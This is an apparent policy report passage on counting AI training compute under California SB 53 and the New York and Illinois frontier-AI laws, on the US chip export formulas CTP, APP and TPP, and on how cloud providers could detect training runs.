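By then California's legislature had already borrowed the phrase for a 2024 bill, SB 1047, which would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations at a cost above $100 million (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). It would also have covered any model made by fine-tuning one of these with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill and convened the working group that wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). In September 2025 he signed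 SB 53, which keeps the threshold of 10^26 integer or floating-point operations but drops the cost condition and the separate threshold for fine-tuning.

### What California counts

AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many different tasks. A model that only designs proteins would therefore fall outside the law regardless of its training compute, although the executive order would have required a report on it above 10^23 operations.

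The total must include the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification the developer applies afterwards. California has no equivalent of the European Commission's annex, which gives a formula, a margin of error and a list of exclusions, so developers have to make several choices themselves.

If the standard formula gives 8 × 10^25 operations for training a model, recomputing all the activations raises the number the chips execute to about 1.07 × 10^26. The Commission doesn't count the recomputation, but California's law refers to the computing power used to train the model, which sounds more like the operations executed. On that reading, the model is above the 10^26 threshold.

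Synthetic data raises the opposite problem. If we multiply Company A's figures by ten, it uses 8 × 10^25 operations for training and 4 × 10^25 to write private synthetic text. The Commission would count both, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26. California's list doesn't mention generating data or training a teacher model. The list may not be complete, since the law only lists what the total "shall include", but the more natural reading leaves Company A at 8 × 10^25, with no duties.

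The word "integer" in California's law closes a gap in the EU definition, under which a model trained entirely in whole-number arithmetic could have a total of zero. Read literally, though, it also covers the additions that training software uses to keep track of batches and find data in memory, which no engineer includes in a training total. An optical chip arguably performs neither integer nor floating-point operations, so the definition may leave out its computation. Defining "operations" as the arithmetic that a digital chip would need for the network itself would solve both problems, but the law doesn't do this.

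### Companies that build on another company's model

In *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, Curl (2025) asks what happens when a company fine-tunes an open model such as Alibaba's Qwen. If the base model's compute counts, Airbnb could become a frontier developer by adapting Qwen for customer service, but it might not be able to tell, because Alibaba didn't disclose how much compute Qwen took. If that compute doesn't count, companies could avoid the law by building products close to the frontier on open models.

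The definition of a frontier developer seems to settle most of this. It covers a person who has trained a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power on it to meet the threshold. Airbnb's fine-tuned model might be a frontier model, since the compute total includes the original training run, but Airbnb itself would have used only a tiny part of that total, so it seems to fall outside the definition. One could argue the opposite because the threshold refers back to a count that includes the original run, but then the words about what the person has used would have very little effect.

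The narrower reading leaves the same gap as the EU guidelines. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25, the result is a frontier model, but neither company is its frontier developer, so neither has duties.

### Two levels of duties

Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one, with basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than a billion dollars of damage, in one incident. It counts only incidents in which a model helps someone make a weapon of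 mass destruction, commits a serious crime largely on its own or escapes its developer's control.

The duties that lead to safety evaluations apply only to large frontier developers, meaning those whose revenue, including affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it tests for dangerous capabilities, when it uses outside testers and what it does about the results. Its report on each new model must summarise the risk assessments. It must also regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally.

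The law lets each large developer decide, in a framework it publishes, which capabilities to test for and what results would be worrying. It doesn't prescribe particular tests, but a developer can break the law by not following its own framework.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act originally went further than California on distillation. According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it covered models trained with more than 10^26 "computational operations" at a compute cost above $100 million, as well as models distilled from them. The distillation clause applied to a smaller model with similar capabilities that was trained using the larger model or its outputs. Such a model could have been covered even if its own training took only 3 × 10^24 operations.

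New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports. The amendment removed both the distillation clause and the cost condition, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The bill text from the New York State Senate (2026) repeats California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word, including what must be counted in the compute total. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

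The two states still differ on enforcement. A developer in New York has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can adopt further rules. Penalties for a large developer can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, uses the same count and revenue condition. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the law's main addition as a yearly audit by an independent third party. In the version of the bill before the signed one, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, audits start in 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report.

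The audit duty applies only to companies that already qualify as large frontier developers. If a company counts 9 × 10^25 operations for its only large model because it left out some of the computation, it doesn't have to hire an auditor, who might have found the error.

That version of the Illinois bill also omits California's "has used" wording. It covers whoever trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", and those specifications include the original run. Curl's worry about Airbnb therefore seems more serious in Illinois than in California.

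### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-4.5's final training run very likely used more compute than GPT-5's. It gives no total in operations for either model. It relies on spending estimates, the benchmark gains from newer training methods, and the pressures OpenAI faced at the time.

Until recently, most developers used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, which is everything they do to a model after the first long training run. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to use far more compute effectively in post-training. Epoch AI estimates that with these methods a developer could cut pre-training compute by roughly a factor of ten and reach the same performance. In its example, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training gives the same performance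 as spending $200 million on pre-training under the old methods.

This explains how OpenAI could have built a better model with less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, post-training a larger model takes more time and more experiments, and it requires suitable training problems, which OpenAI may not have had. Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, and people had been expecting a "GPT-5" since 2023, so OpenAI probably scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could and released the result.

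The factor of ten is the least certain number in the argument. Epoch AI calls it a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies with the benchmark. But GPT-5 could have needed less compute even with a smaller saving, so the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact factor.

Applying SB 53 requires compute totals, and only rough ones are available. At 40% utilisation, Nvidia H100s take about 70 million chip-hours to perform 10^26 operations. At $2 per chip-hour, about the price used in DeepSeek-V3's $6 million budget, that costs $140 million. Epoch AI puts the cost of GPT-4.5 at around $200 million, which would buy 1.4 × 10^26 operations at that rate. A note to the same analysis suggests that GPT-4.5 cost only slightly less than the roughly $500 million spent on xAI's Grok 4, which would give up to 3.6 × 10^26.

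Another estimate starts from GPT-4. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts GPT-4.5's pre-training compute at ten times GPT-4's. Outsiders commonly estimate GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 operations, so GPT-4.5 would come to about 2 × 10^26. All of these estimates for GPT-4.5 are above California's threshold.

The comparison with GPT-4.5 gives only an upper limit on GPT-5's compute. If GPT-4.5 took 2 × 10^26 operations, GPT-5 would be below the 10^26 threshold at a third of that (about 7 × 10^25) and above it at two thirds (about 1.3 × 10^26). Epoch AI has published nothing that rules out either case.

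SB 53 took effect in January 2026, after GPT-5's release, so the threshold matters for any substantially modified version OpenAI has released since. OpenAI's revenue is far above $500 million, and GPT-4.5 probably made it a frontier developer. But its duties to publish risk assessments apply only to its frontier models. If a version of GPT-5 is below 10^26, California can't require OpenAI to report on the risks of releasing it. OpenAI voluntarily published safety tests for GPT-5.

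### Counting reinforcement learning

The new post-training methods consist mostly of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. In a common version, the model first writes, say, eight attempts at a maths problem with a known answer. Each may be thousands of tokens long, and they differ because the model picks tokens partly at random.

A program then scores each attempt 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If two of the eight are right, the average score is 0.25. The training software subtracts this average from each score, which leaves +0.75 for each right attempt and −0.25 for each wrong one.

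Finally, the software runs the attempts through the network again, forward and backward, and adjusts the parameters. This makes the tokens in the right attempts more probable and those in the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these numbers. Over many problems, the model learns methods that tend to produce right answers, such as checking its work. If all eight attempts fail, every number is zero and the model learns nothing from them, even though generating them used computation.

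Generating an attempt takes two operations per parameter per token, and the update takes six. Scoring takes almost no compute if a program compares answers, but if another model does it, that model's forward passes take two operations per token for each of its own parameters.

SB 53 names reinforcement learning, so the updates clearly count. The attempts very probably count too, since there is no reinforcement learning without them, but a developer who wanted a low total might call them data generation. Consider a model with 200 billion parameters, all of them active, whose developer uses only a quarter of the attempts for updates:

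| Stage | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 67 trillion | 8.0 × 10^25 |
| Writing attempts | 40 trillion | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| Updates on a quarter of the attempts | 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 |

The total is 1.08 × 10^26 with the attempts and 9.2 × 10^25 without them. In AlphaGo Zero, producing the moves took over 500 times as much arithmetic as learning from them, so not counting move production would remove almost all of the total.

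Running a scoring model probably counts as part of reinforcement learning. It is less clear whether training the scoring model or using another model to write the practice problems counts. Experiments to find out which problems are worth using most likely don't count, because they don't train the released model, though they can be a large expense. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI may have used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 if experiments are included, since the company's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

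### Compute spent while answering

Reinforcement learning also changes how much a model computes when people use it. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and tends to do better on hard problems when it can write more. For a model with 200 billion parameters, a 500-token answer takes about 2 × 10^14 operations. If the model first writes 50,000 tokens of working, the total rises to about 2 × 10^16, roughly a hundred times as much, while its training compute stays the same.

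The gain from this extra working can be large compared with the gain from training. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used benchmark results for OpenAI's reasoning models to show that a hundred times more compute per answer typically improves performance as much as ten thousand times more compute for reinforcement learning. Such an increase in training was feasible when developers used very little compute for reinforcement learning, but starting from 10^22 operations, it would reach 10^26, California's whole threshold. Ord therefore expects most further gains from this approach to come from longer working at the time of use.

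More of a model's performance may come from compute that no training threshold includes. A company could test a model with a limit of 5,000 reasoning tokens and later sell it with a limit of 500,000. The compute count would stay the same because the company changed no parameters. Under SB 53, the company might not need to file a new report, since it isn't clear that a higher limit makes a "substantially modified version". Adding up the compute spent on all users wouldn't help much, because the total mostly measures how popular a model is. A better rule would require developers to test a model at the highest limit they plan to allow.

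### How well training compute tracks risk

Heim and Koessler defend using training compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer review. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that existing thresholds are likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast. Hooker points to small models that outperform much larger ones from a year or two earlier. She would prefer thresholds that are updated as the field changes and combined with other measures of risk.

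They agree that compute is an imperfect measure but disagree about whether it is good enough for a first step. It is acceptable for a filter to let harmless models through if the next step is a test that takes little effort to run, but a dangerous model that the filter misses is never tested. So the important evidence is about capable models with low compute totals.

Much of the evidence since 2024 supports Hooker. According to Epoch AI, most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, while the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year. If GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 operations, most of those models were below 6 × 10^25, so they fell outside California's definition. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth was above that level but did not clearly beat its rivals. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that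 xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

But the same figures give some support to a lower filter. Models between 2 × 10^25 and 6 × 10^25 exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25, and GPT-5 probably does too. On this evidence, a filter at 10^25 would have covered most of the best models of 2025, while one at 10^26 would have missed many of them. The EU can also designate a model below its threshold, but SB 53's definition gives no official that power.

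A fixed threshold also covers less over time as training methods improve. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* notes that efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be matched with 10^25 in about four and a half years. Epoch AI's estimate for the new post-training methods implies a tenfold saving in about one year, so a legislature that wants to keep its threshold unchanged may be too optimistic if it assumes the 16-month rate will hold.

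Epoch AI expected the drop in training compute to be temporary. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute about tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at a hundredth of pre-training compute would match it in eight months, and further growth would then noticeably raise the total. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. If training compute keeps growing this way, the most advanced models will be above 10^26 again, along with many that are no longer close to the frontier.

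Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will have passed 10^26. They also considered a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. This threshold would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year, which would keep the number of evaluations manageable. However, a developer would need to know the size of its competitors' largest runs, and companies often keep that secret.

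### Rules for developers instead of models

Some proposals would avoid most of the compute counting by regulating companies rather than individual models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggested basing duties on features of the developer, such as its spending on AI research and development. A covered company would have to manage the risks of all its advanced work, however much compute any one model used.

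SB 53 already does this in part through its revenue condition, but a company has to pass both tests. This table compares three rules, assuming revenue above $500 million except where stated. It shows whether the developer would have to publish risk assessments for the model:

| Model | SB 53 | SB 53 with a threshold of 10^25 | Rule based on research spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer's best model, at 6 × 10^25 | No | Yes | Yes |
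| The same developer's distilled student, at 3 × 10^24 | No | No | Yes |
| Well-funded start-up's model at 2 × 10^26, before it has revenue | No | No | Yes |
| Small company's capable model, at 5 × 10^24 | No | No | No |

In the third case, SB 53 would still require the basic report and incident reports. A rule based on spending covers these examples better because a company can't avoid it by shifting work from one model to another. It also covers private models and changes in how long a model may reason. However, it misses the small company, and a large company would need to manage even its weak models unless the rule exempts them. Regulators would also have to define research spending, which companies could then try to reclassify.

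Only a test of capabilities would find the model in the last row, and the federal government has started to move toward such testing. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, under which agencies design classified benchmarks and the National Security Agency decides which systems are "covered frontier models", according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The Congressional Research Service describes the oversight as voluntary. Testing measures capabilities that a compute threshold only estimates, but someone still needs a filter to choose which models to test.

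### The review due in January 2027

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first report as due on that date. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* says the department stopped taking public comments at the start of June 2026. The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature must then pass, whereas the European Commission can change its threshold through a delegated act. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) warned that numerical thresholds are especially likely to become obsolete, but supported them as a way to keep rules narrow.

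Curl suggests counting all the compute behind a model but limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial business in developing AI, which would leave out Airbnb. Curl also thinks the department may need to include a teacher model's compute in a student model's total, although that compute is hard to trace. Including it would restore much of what New York removed and go beyond the EU's treatment of distillation, which leaves out the teacher's training.

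Under SB 53, the department must weigh whether developers can find out early, ideally before training, whether the rules apply to them, and whether the test is simple and outsiders can check it. The department must also follow any definition in a federal law or regulation as far as that fits SB 53's purposes, but it isn't clear that an executive order qualifies. Classified benchmarks would do badly on the other criteria because a developer can't run them before training and the public can't check the results. Revenue does well on all of those criteria but has little to do with what a model can do. Training compute falls in between, because a developer can estimate it in advance, but SB 53 would need a proper counting rule before outsiders could check the result for a model as close to the threshold as GPT-5 may be.

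## US chip export controls: three formulas for a processor's performance

US export controls require a licence to sell certain products abroad, usually because a foreign military could use them. For computers, this requirement has depended on how fast the machine can calculate since long before anyone proposed a compute threshold for AI. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, has used three formulas to measure this speed since the early 1990s. Each gives a rate, like FLOP/s, not a total.

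### Composite Theoretical Performance

The first formula, Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), gave partial credit for operations on short numbers. For a single processor it was

CTP = R × (1/3 + W/96)

where R is the number of operations per second, in millions, and W is the word length, meaning the number of bits in each number. An operation on 64-bit numbers counted in full, since 1/3 + 64/96 = 1, while one on 16-bit numbers counted as half. The unit was the MTOPS, a million theoretical operations per second. For a machine with several processors, the exporter added up their scores, with discounts that depended on how they were connected.

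The government wanted to restrict computers that could help design weapons. The *Commerce Control List* (2001), for example, subjected computers above 6,500 MTOPS to an extra control meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

The limits quickly became outdated. Until the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994) changed the definition, a machine with 195 MTOPS was legally a supercomputer. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003), by the end of 2003 a company could ship a machine with almost a thousand times that score without a licence, except to embargoed or sanctioned countries. The same bureau acknowledged in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) that a 500 MTOPS figure had stayed in the regulations because officials repeatedly overlooked it when they raised the main limit.

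Officials could fix an outdated limit by raising it, but the formula had a problem of its own. In the late 1990s, makers of ordinary PC processors added instructions for sound and video that split one 64-bit store into several shorter numbers and worked on all of them at once. CTP's weights fall more slowly than the word length, so splitting the store raised the score:

| Word length | Numbers that fit in 64 bits | Weight of each operation | Combined score |
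|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 bits | 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 16 bits | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 8 bits | 8 | 0.42 | 3.33 |

These instructions were little help with physics simulations, which need long numbers. The Bureau of Industry and Security found that counting them overstated a machine's scientific capability by up to a factor of two. Under CTP, clusters of cheap processors also scored about as high as vector supercomputers, whose processors apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers. The government considered the vector machines far more useful for weapons work.

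### Adjusted Peak Performance

In April 2006 the Bureau switched to Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), which the United States had agreed with the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate their export controls. APP counts only floating-point additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more:

APP = sum over all processors of (weight × 64-bit operations per second)

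The weight is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. The unit is the weighted teraflop (WT), which is a trillion weighted operations per second.

An ordinary processor that performs four 64-bit operations per clock cycle and runs at 3 billion cycles per second scores 0.3 × 12 billion operations per second, or 0.0036 WT. A vector processor with the same raw speed scores 0.0108 WT. The new limit for most purposes was 0.75 WT, so exceeding it took 209 of the ordinary processors but only 70 of the vector ones.

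Officials chose the values 0.9 and 0.3 after looking at how fast both kinds of machine ran benchmarks and real applications, much as an engineer estimates utilisation. The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the 0.3 a rough approximation. Officials set the limit itself partly by looking at a public ranking of the world's fastest computers. The ranking already included Chinese clusters built from ordinary processors, so it was no longer possible to deny China that much computing power.

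The government had considered simpler measures, such as counting processors, and more elaborate ones that included the speed of memory and of the links between processors. It rejected them because they were hard to define or needed even more confidential data from manufacturers. APP was supposed to be easier to calculate than CTP, but an advisory committee's explanation of it, *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2006), is 32 pages long.

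APP was a sensible measure for simulating explosions, but it is a poor one for AI because neural networks train well on short numbers, and APP doesn't count operations on them. The Nvidia H800s used to train DeepSeek-V3 each perform only about 1 trillion 64-bit operations per second, while the older A100 can reach 19.5 trillion. If both chips are given the same weight, the A100's APP is almost twenty times the H800's. Yet in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI, the H800 is about three times as fast.

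The Bureau kept APP for complete computers, and Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* quotes a rule that raised the APP limit in 2011. The government added a different formula for AI chips.

### Total Processing Performance

In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. It was concerned about their use in weapons and surveillance, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised the rule a year later. The 2022 version multiplied a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip needed a licence if the result was at least 4,800 and the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

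The 2023 revision named the first quantity Total Processing Performance (TPP) and defined it as

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulates per second) × (bit length)

The factor of 2 is there because a multiply-accumulate is one multiplication and one addition. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. If a chip supports several formats, its highest score counts.

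An A100 performs 156 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers, which datasheets give as 312 trillion FLOP/s. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992, just above 4,800. These are the scores for the A100 and its successor, the H100, in two formats:

| Chip | Bit length | Peak rate (trillion operations per second) | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 16 | 312 | 4,992 |
| A100 | 8 | 624 | 4,992 |
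| H100 | 16 | 989 | 15,824 |
| H100 | 8 | 1,979 | 15,832 |

The scores for the two formats match because halving the bits doubles the rate. Splitting a store into shorter pieces therefore no longer raises the score, which fixes CTP's problem with short numbers. Not all chips follow this pattern, though. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra performs about three times as many 4-bit operations per second as 8-bit ones, so its 4-bit rate sets its TPP.

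The TPP formula doesn't count multiplications that a chip skips because a weight is zero. If at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, an A100 can skip the multiplications for two of them. Nvidia advertises 624 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s for this case, compared with 312 trillion otherwise. Counting the skipped multiplications would double the A100's TPP to 9,984. Few developers train large models with weights zeroed in this pattern.

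Even the 2022 rule didn't weight operations by bit length in every threshold. KPMG (2022) quotes the rule's definition of a supercomputer as a system with 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic or 200 in 32-bit, which is the same weighting, since 100 × 64 = 200 × 32. But ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) also lists a lighter control on chips that perform 8 trillion operations per second, and that threshold doesn't specify a bit length.

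The 2022 rule multiplied the number of operations by 8 for analog chips, which have no bits to count. The 2023 version dropped this provision and applies to chips with "digital processing units". A chip that multiplied matrices with light and had little digital circuitry would therefore seem to fall outside the rule, regardless of its speed.

### Redesigned chips and performance density

Nvidia responded to the 2022 rule with the H800, which matched the H100's speed in 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic but exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. Because the rule required a licence only for chips with both a high score and a fast connection, Nvidia could sell the H800 to China without one. The slower connection made training somewhat harder, but engineers could work around it, as DeepSeek did.

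In October 2023 the Bureau removed the condition on connection speed. Its stated reason, quoted in Export Compliance Daily, was that chips below the 2022 limits were still useful for training. The main rule now covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a "performance density" of at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with modern, three-dimensional transistors.

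The density test stops a manufacturer from selling one restricted chip as several small ones. An A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and an area of 826 square millimetres, so its density is about 6.04. If Nvidia cut the design into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of only 1,664 but the same density, so each would still need a licence. Four equal chips, with a TPP of 1,248 each, would not need licences, but a buyer would have to connect four times as many chips. The A100 is just above both the TPP threshold of 4,800 and the density threshold of 5.92, so officials probably chose those numbers with that chip in mind.

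A second tier covers weaker chips, those with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just outside both ranges. Nvidia had cut its arithmetic speed to less than a sixth of the H100's but given it faster memory. The faster memory made it good at running trained models, because a chip that generates text one token at a time spends much of its time reading parameters from memory. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 anyway, and for other chips with similar memory or connection speeds.

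None of these formulas contained a mathematical mistake, and two exporters who apply one of them to the same datasheet should get the same number. The government gave up CTP because PC processors had acquired instructions for video, needed something other than APP because AI developers had moved to short numbers, and rewrote the 2022 rule within about a year because Nvidia had designed a chip around it. Each time, officials had to look at what engineers were building and what customers did with it. For the 2023 revision, the Bureau of Industry and Security consulted extensively with industry experts on its technical committees. This history strongly supports the empirical view of how to define a unit of computation, because it shows that an exact formula can measure something that no longer matters.

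### Is an 8-bit operation worth half a 16-bit one?

Under the export rules, an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one. The European Commission counts them equally for its 10^25 threshold, so an hour on the same chip can add twice as much to a model's total if the developer uses 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones.

For example, a thousand H100s running for 180 days at 40% utilisation perform about 6.2 × 10^24 operations in 16-bit arithmetic, which is below the European threshold. In 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation, they perform about 1.2 × 10^25, which is above it. If we weighted each operation by its bit length, counting a 16-bit operation as one, both runs would total about 6.2 × 10^24.

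The better count depends on how much a model learns from an 8-bit operation. If it learns as much as from a 16-bit operation, the second run is twice as much training, because the network has processed twice as many tokens. Before training V3, DeepSeek tested this by training two smaller models in both formats, one with about 16 billion parameters and one with about 230 billion, each on roughly a trillion tokens. The prediction error with 8-bit arithmetic stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit. DeepSeek judged that close enough to train V3 mostly in 8-bit arithmetic.

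There is less evidence for 4-bit training, but it supports the same conclusion. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (Nvidia, 2025) describes training a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, mostly in 4-bit arithmetic. The model's prediction error was 1% to 1.5% higher than that of an 8-bit version, but it scored 62.58% on a difficult multiple-choice test, compared with 62.62% for the 8-bit version. The researchers had to keep some layers at higher precision. The run used about 7 × 10^23 operations by the standard formula, so it doesn't show that the method works at the scale of the largest models.

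Other results suggest that operations lose value as the numbers get shorter. In *Scaling Laws for Precision*, Tanishq Kumar and colleagues (2024) fitted a formula to 465 small training runs. They estimated that 7 or 8 bits give the best model for a fixed budget, assuming that the computing resources an operation uses are proportional to its bits. With much shorter numbers, the savings would not make up for the loss in quality. The way a format uses its bits also matters. When the Nvidia researchers compared two 4-bit formats, one needed 36% more tokens to reach the same error, though both formats get the same weight under either convention.

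So equal counting tracks useful training better, clearly for 8-bit arithmetic and probably for 4-bit. A 4-bit operation is slightly less useful than a 16-bit one, but much more than a quarter as useful. Equal counting would become inaccurate if developers used much lower precision, since multiplying two single bits is clearly less useful than multiplying two 16-bit numbers. A regulator would then need weights based on experiments, as the 0.9 and 0.3 in APP were.

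TPP is easier to defend as a measure of chips, because officials can't know which format a buyer will use, and most chips get about the same score in all of them. But TPP doesn't distinguish a chip that handles only 16-bit numbers from one that also handles 8-bit numbers at twice the rate. Both could have a TPP of 4,700, even though the second could train a model in little more than half the time.

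### The H200 and the rules of late 2026

The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, so it has the same TPP, about 15,800. This is more than three times the limit. Until January 2026, the government would normally have refused a licence to sell one to China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials now consider such sales case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with its memory, is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The Bureau had rejected memory speed as a criterion in 2006, but the H20 made it difficult to omit.

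| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Case-by-case review possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The rule names the H200 and the MI325X as examples, and the limits appear to have been set to fit them. An exporter also has to show that its sales to China won't delay orders from American customers, and that the total TPP it ships there of any product is no more than half the total it has shipped of that product within the United States. Before each shipment, an independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips to confirm that their performance is no higher than the exporter claims. The exporter must explain any change to the specifications since the product's launch.

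Few H200s have reached China under this policy. A US official told Congress in July that exports had been "minimal", as AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports. In November, Nvidia said it was no longer shipping the chips, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*.

Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that they know will give a company headquartered in China access to more than 12 million TPP in total. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), linked data centres that share work count together, and the rule also covers other countries under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI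 Chips Abroad* (2026) reports an exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops. Whether the rule applies depends partly on what the chips are used for, which performance formulas don't measure.

The same rule repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the government had never enforced. The repeal removed a control on exporting the weights of AI models (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). That control had applied to unpublished models trained with at least 10^26 operations, so for a time the export regulations contained both a weighted rate for chips and an unweighted total for models.

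Twelve million TPP is equivalent to about 760 H100s, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, or about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. ChinaTalk calls this a very small cluster. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s would need nearly 13 months to perform 10^25 operations in 16-bit arithmetic, and about half that time in 8-bit arithmetic. But 760 H800s could repeat the whole training of DeepSeek-V3 in about five months, based on DeepSeek's reported chip hours.

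## Cloud providers: recognising a training run from outside

A regulator who doubts a developer's declared compute total needs a source other than the developer. Many AI companies rent their chips from a cloud provider, such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure, which keeps its own records of what it rented out.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud providers help enforce AI rules, much as banks help enforce rules against money laundering. It distinguishes compute accounting, which estimates how many operations a customer used, from workload classification, which determines what the customer used them for, such as training a model, running a finished one (inference) or simulating a physical process.

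A customer who rents a thousand chips for a month could train one large model, train twenty small ones or answer questions from the public, and the accounts might show the same total number of operations each time. The total is still useful as an upper limit. A customer whose entire use comes to 5 × 10^24 operations can't have trained a model with 10^25 operations on that provider's chips alone.

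### What the provider can see

Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers and learned that providers often already collect the relevant data for billing and for keeping the machines running.

| Signal | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chips rented, and for how long | The most operations the customer could have performed | How busy the chips were, and with what |
| Power draw | Whether the chips were busy, and often the kind of work | The exact count, because power doesn't rise in proportion to speed |
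| Traffic between servers | Which servers worked on the same job | Which model the job belonged to |
| Traffic to the internet | Whether the job exchanged much data with the outside, which training rarely does | What an isolated job was doing |
| How busy each chip's cores are | Steady work, as in training, or variable work, as in inference | Whether the work went into a released model |
| Operations in each number format | A direct count, and a hint that the work is AI if the numbers are short | Which operations the law counts |

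The last signal comes from counters inside the chip, which providers don't usually read for individual customers. Providers normally can't inspect a customer's code or data.

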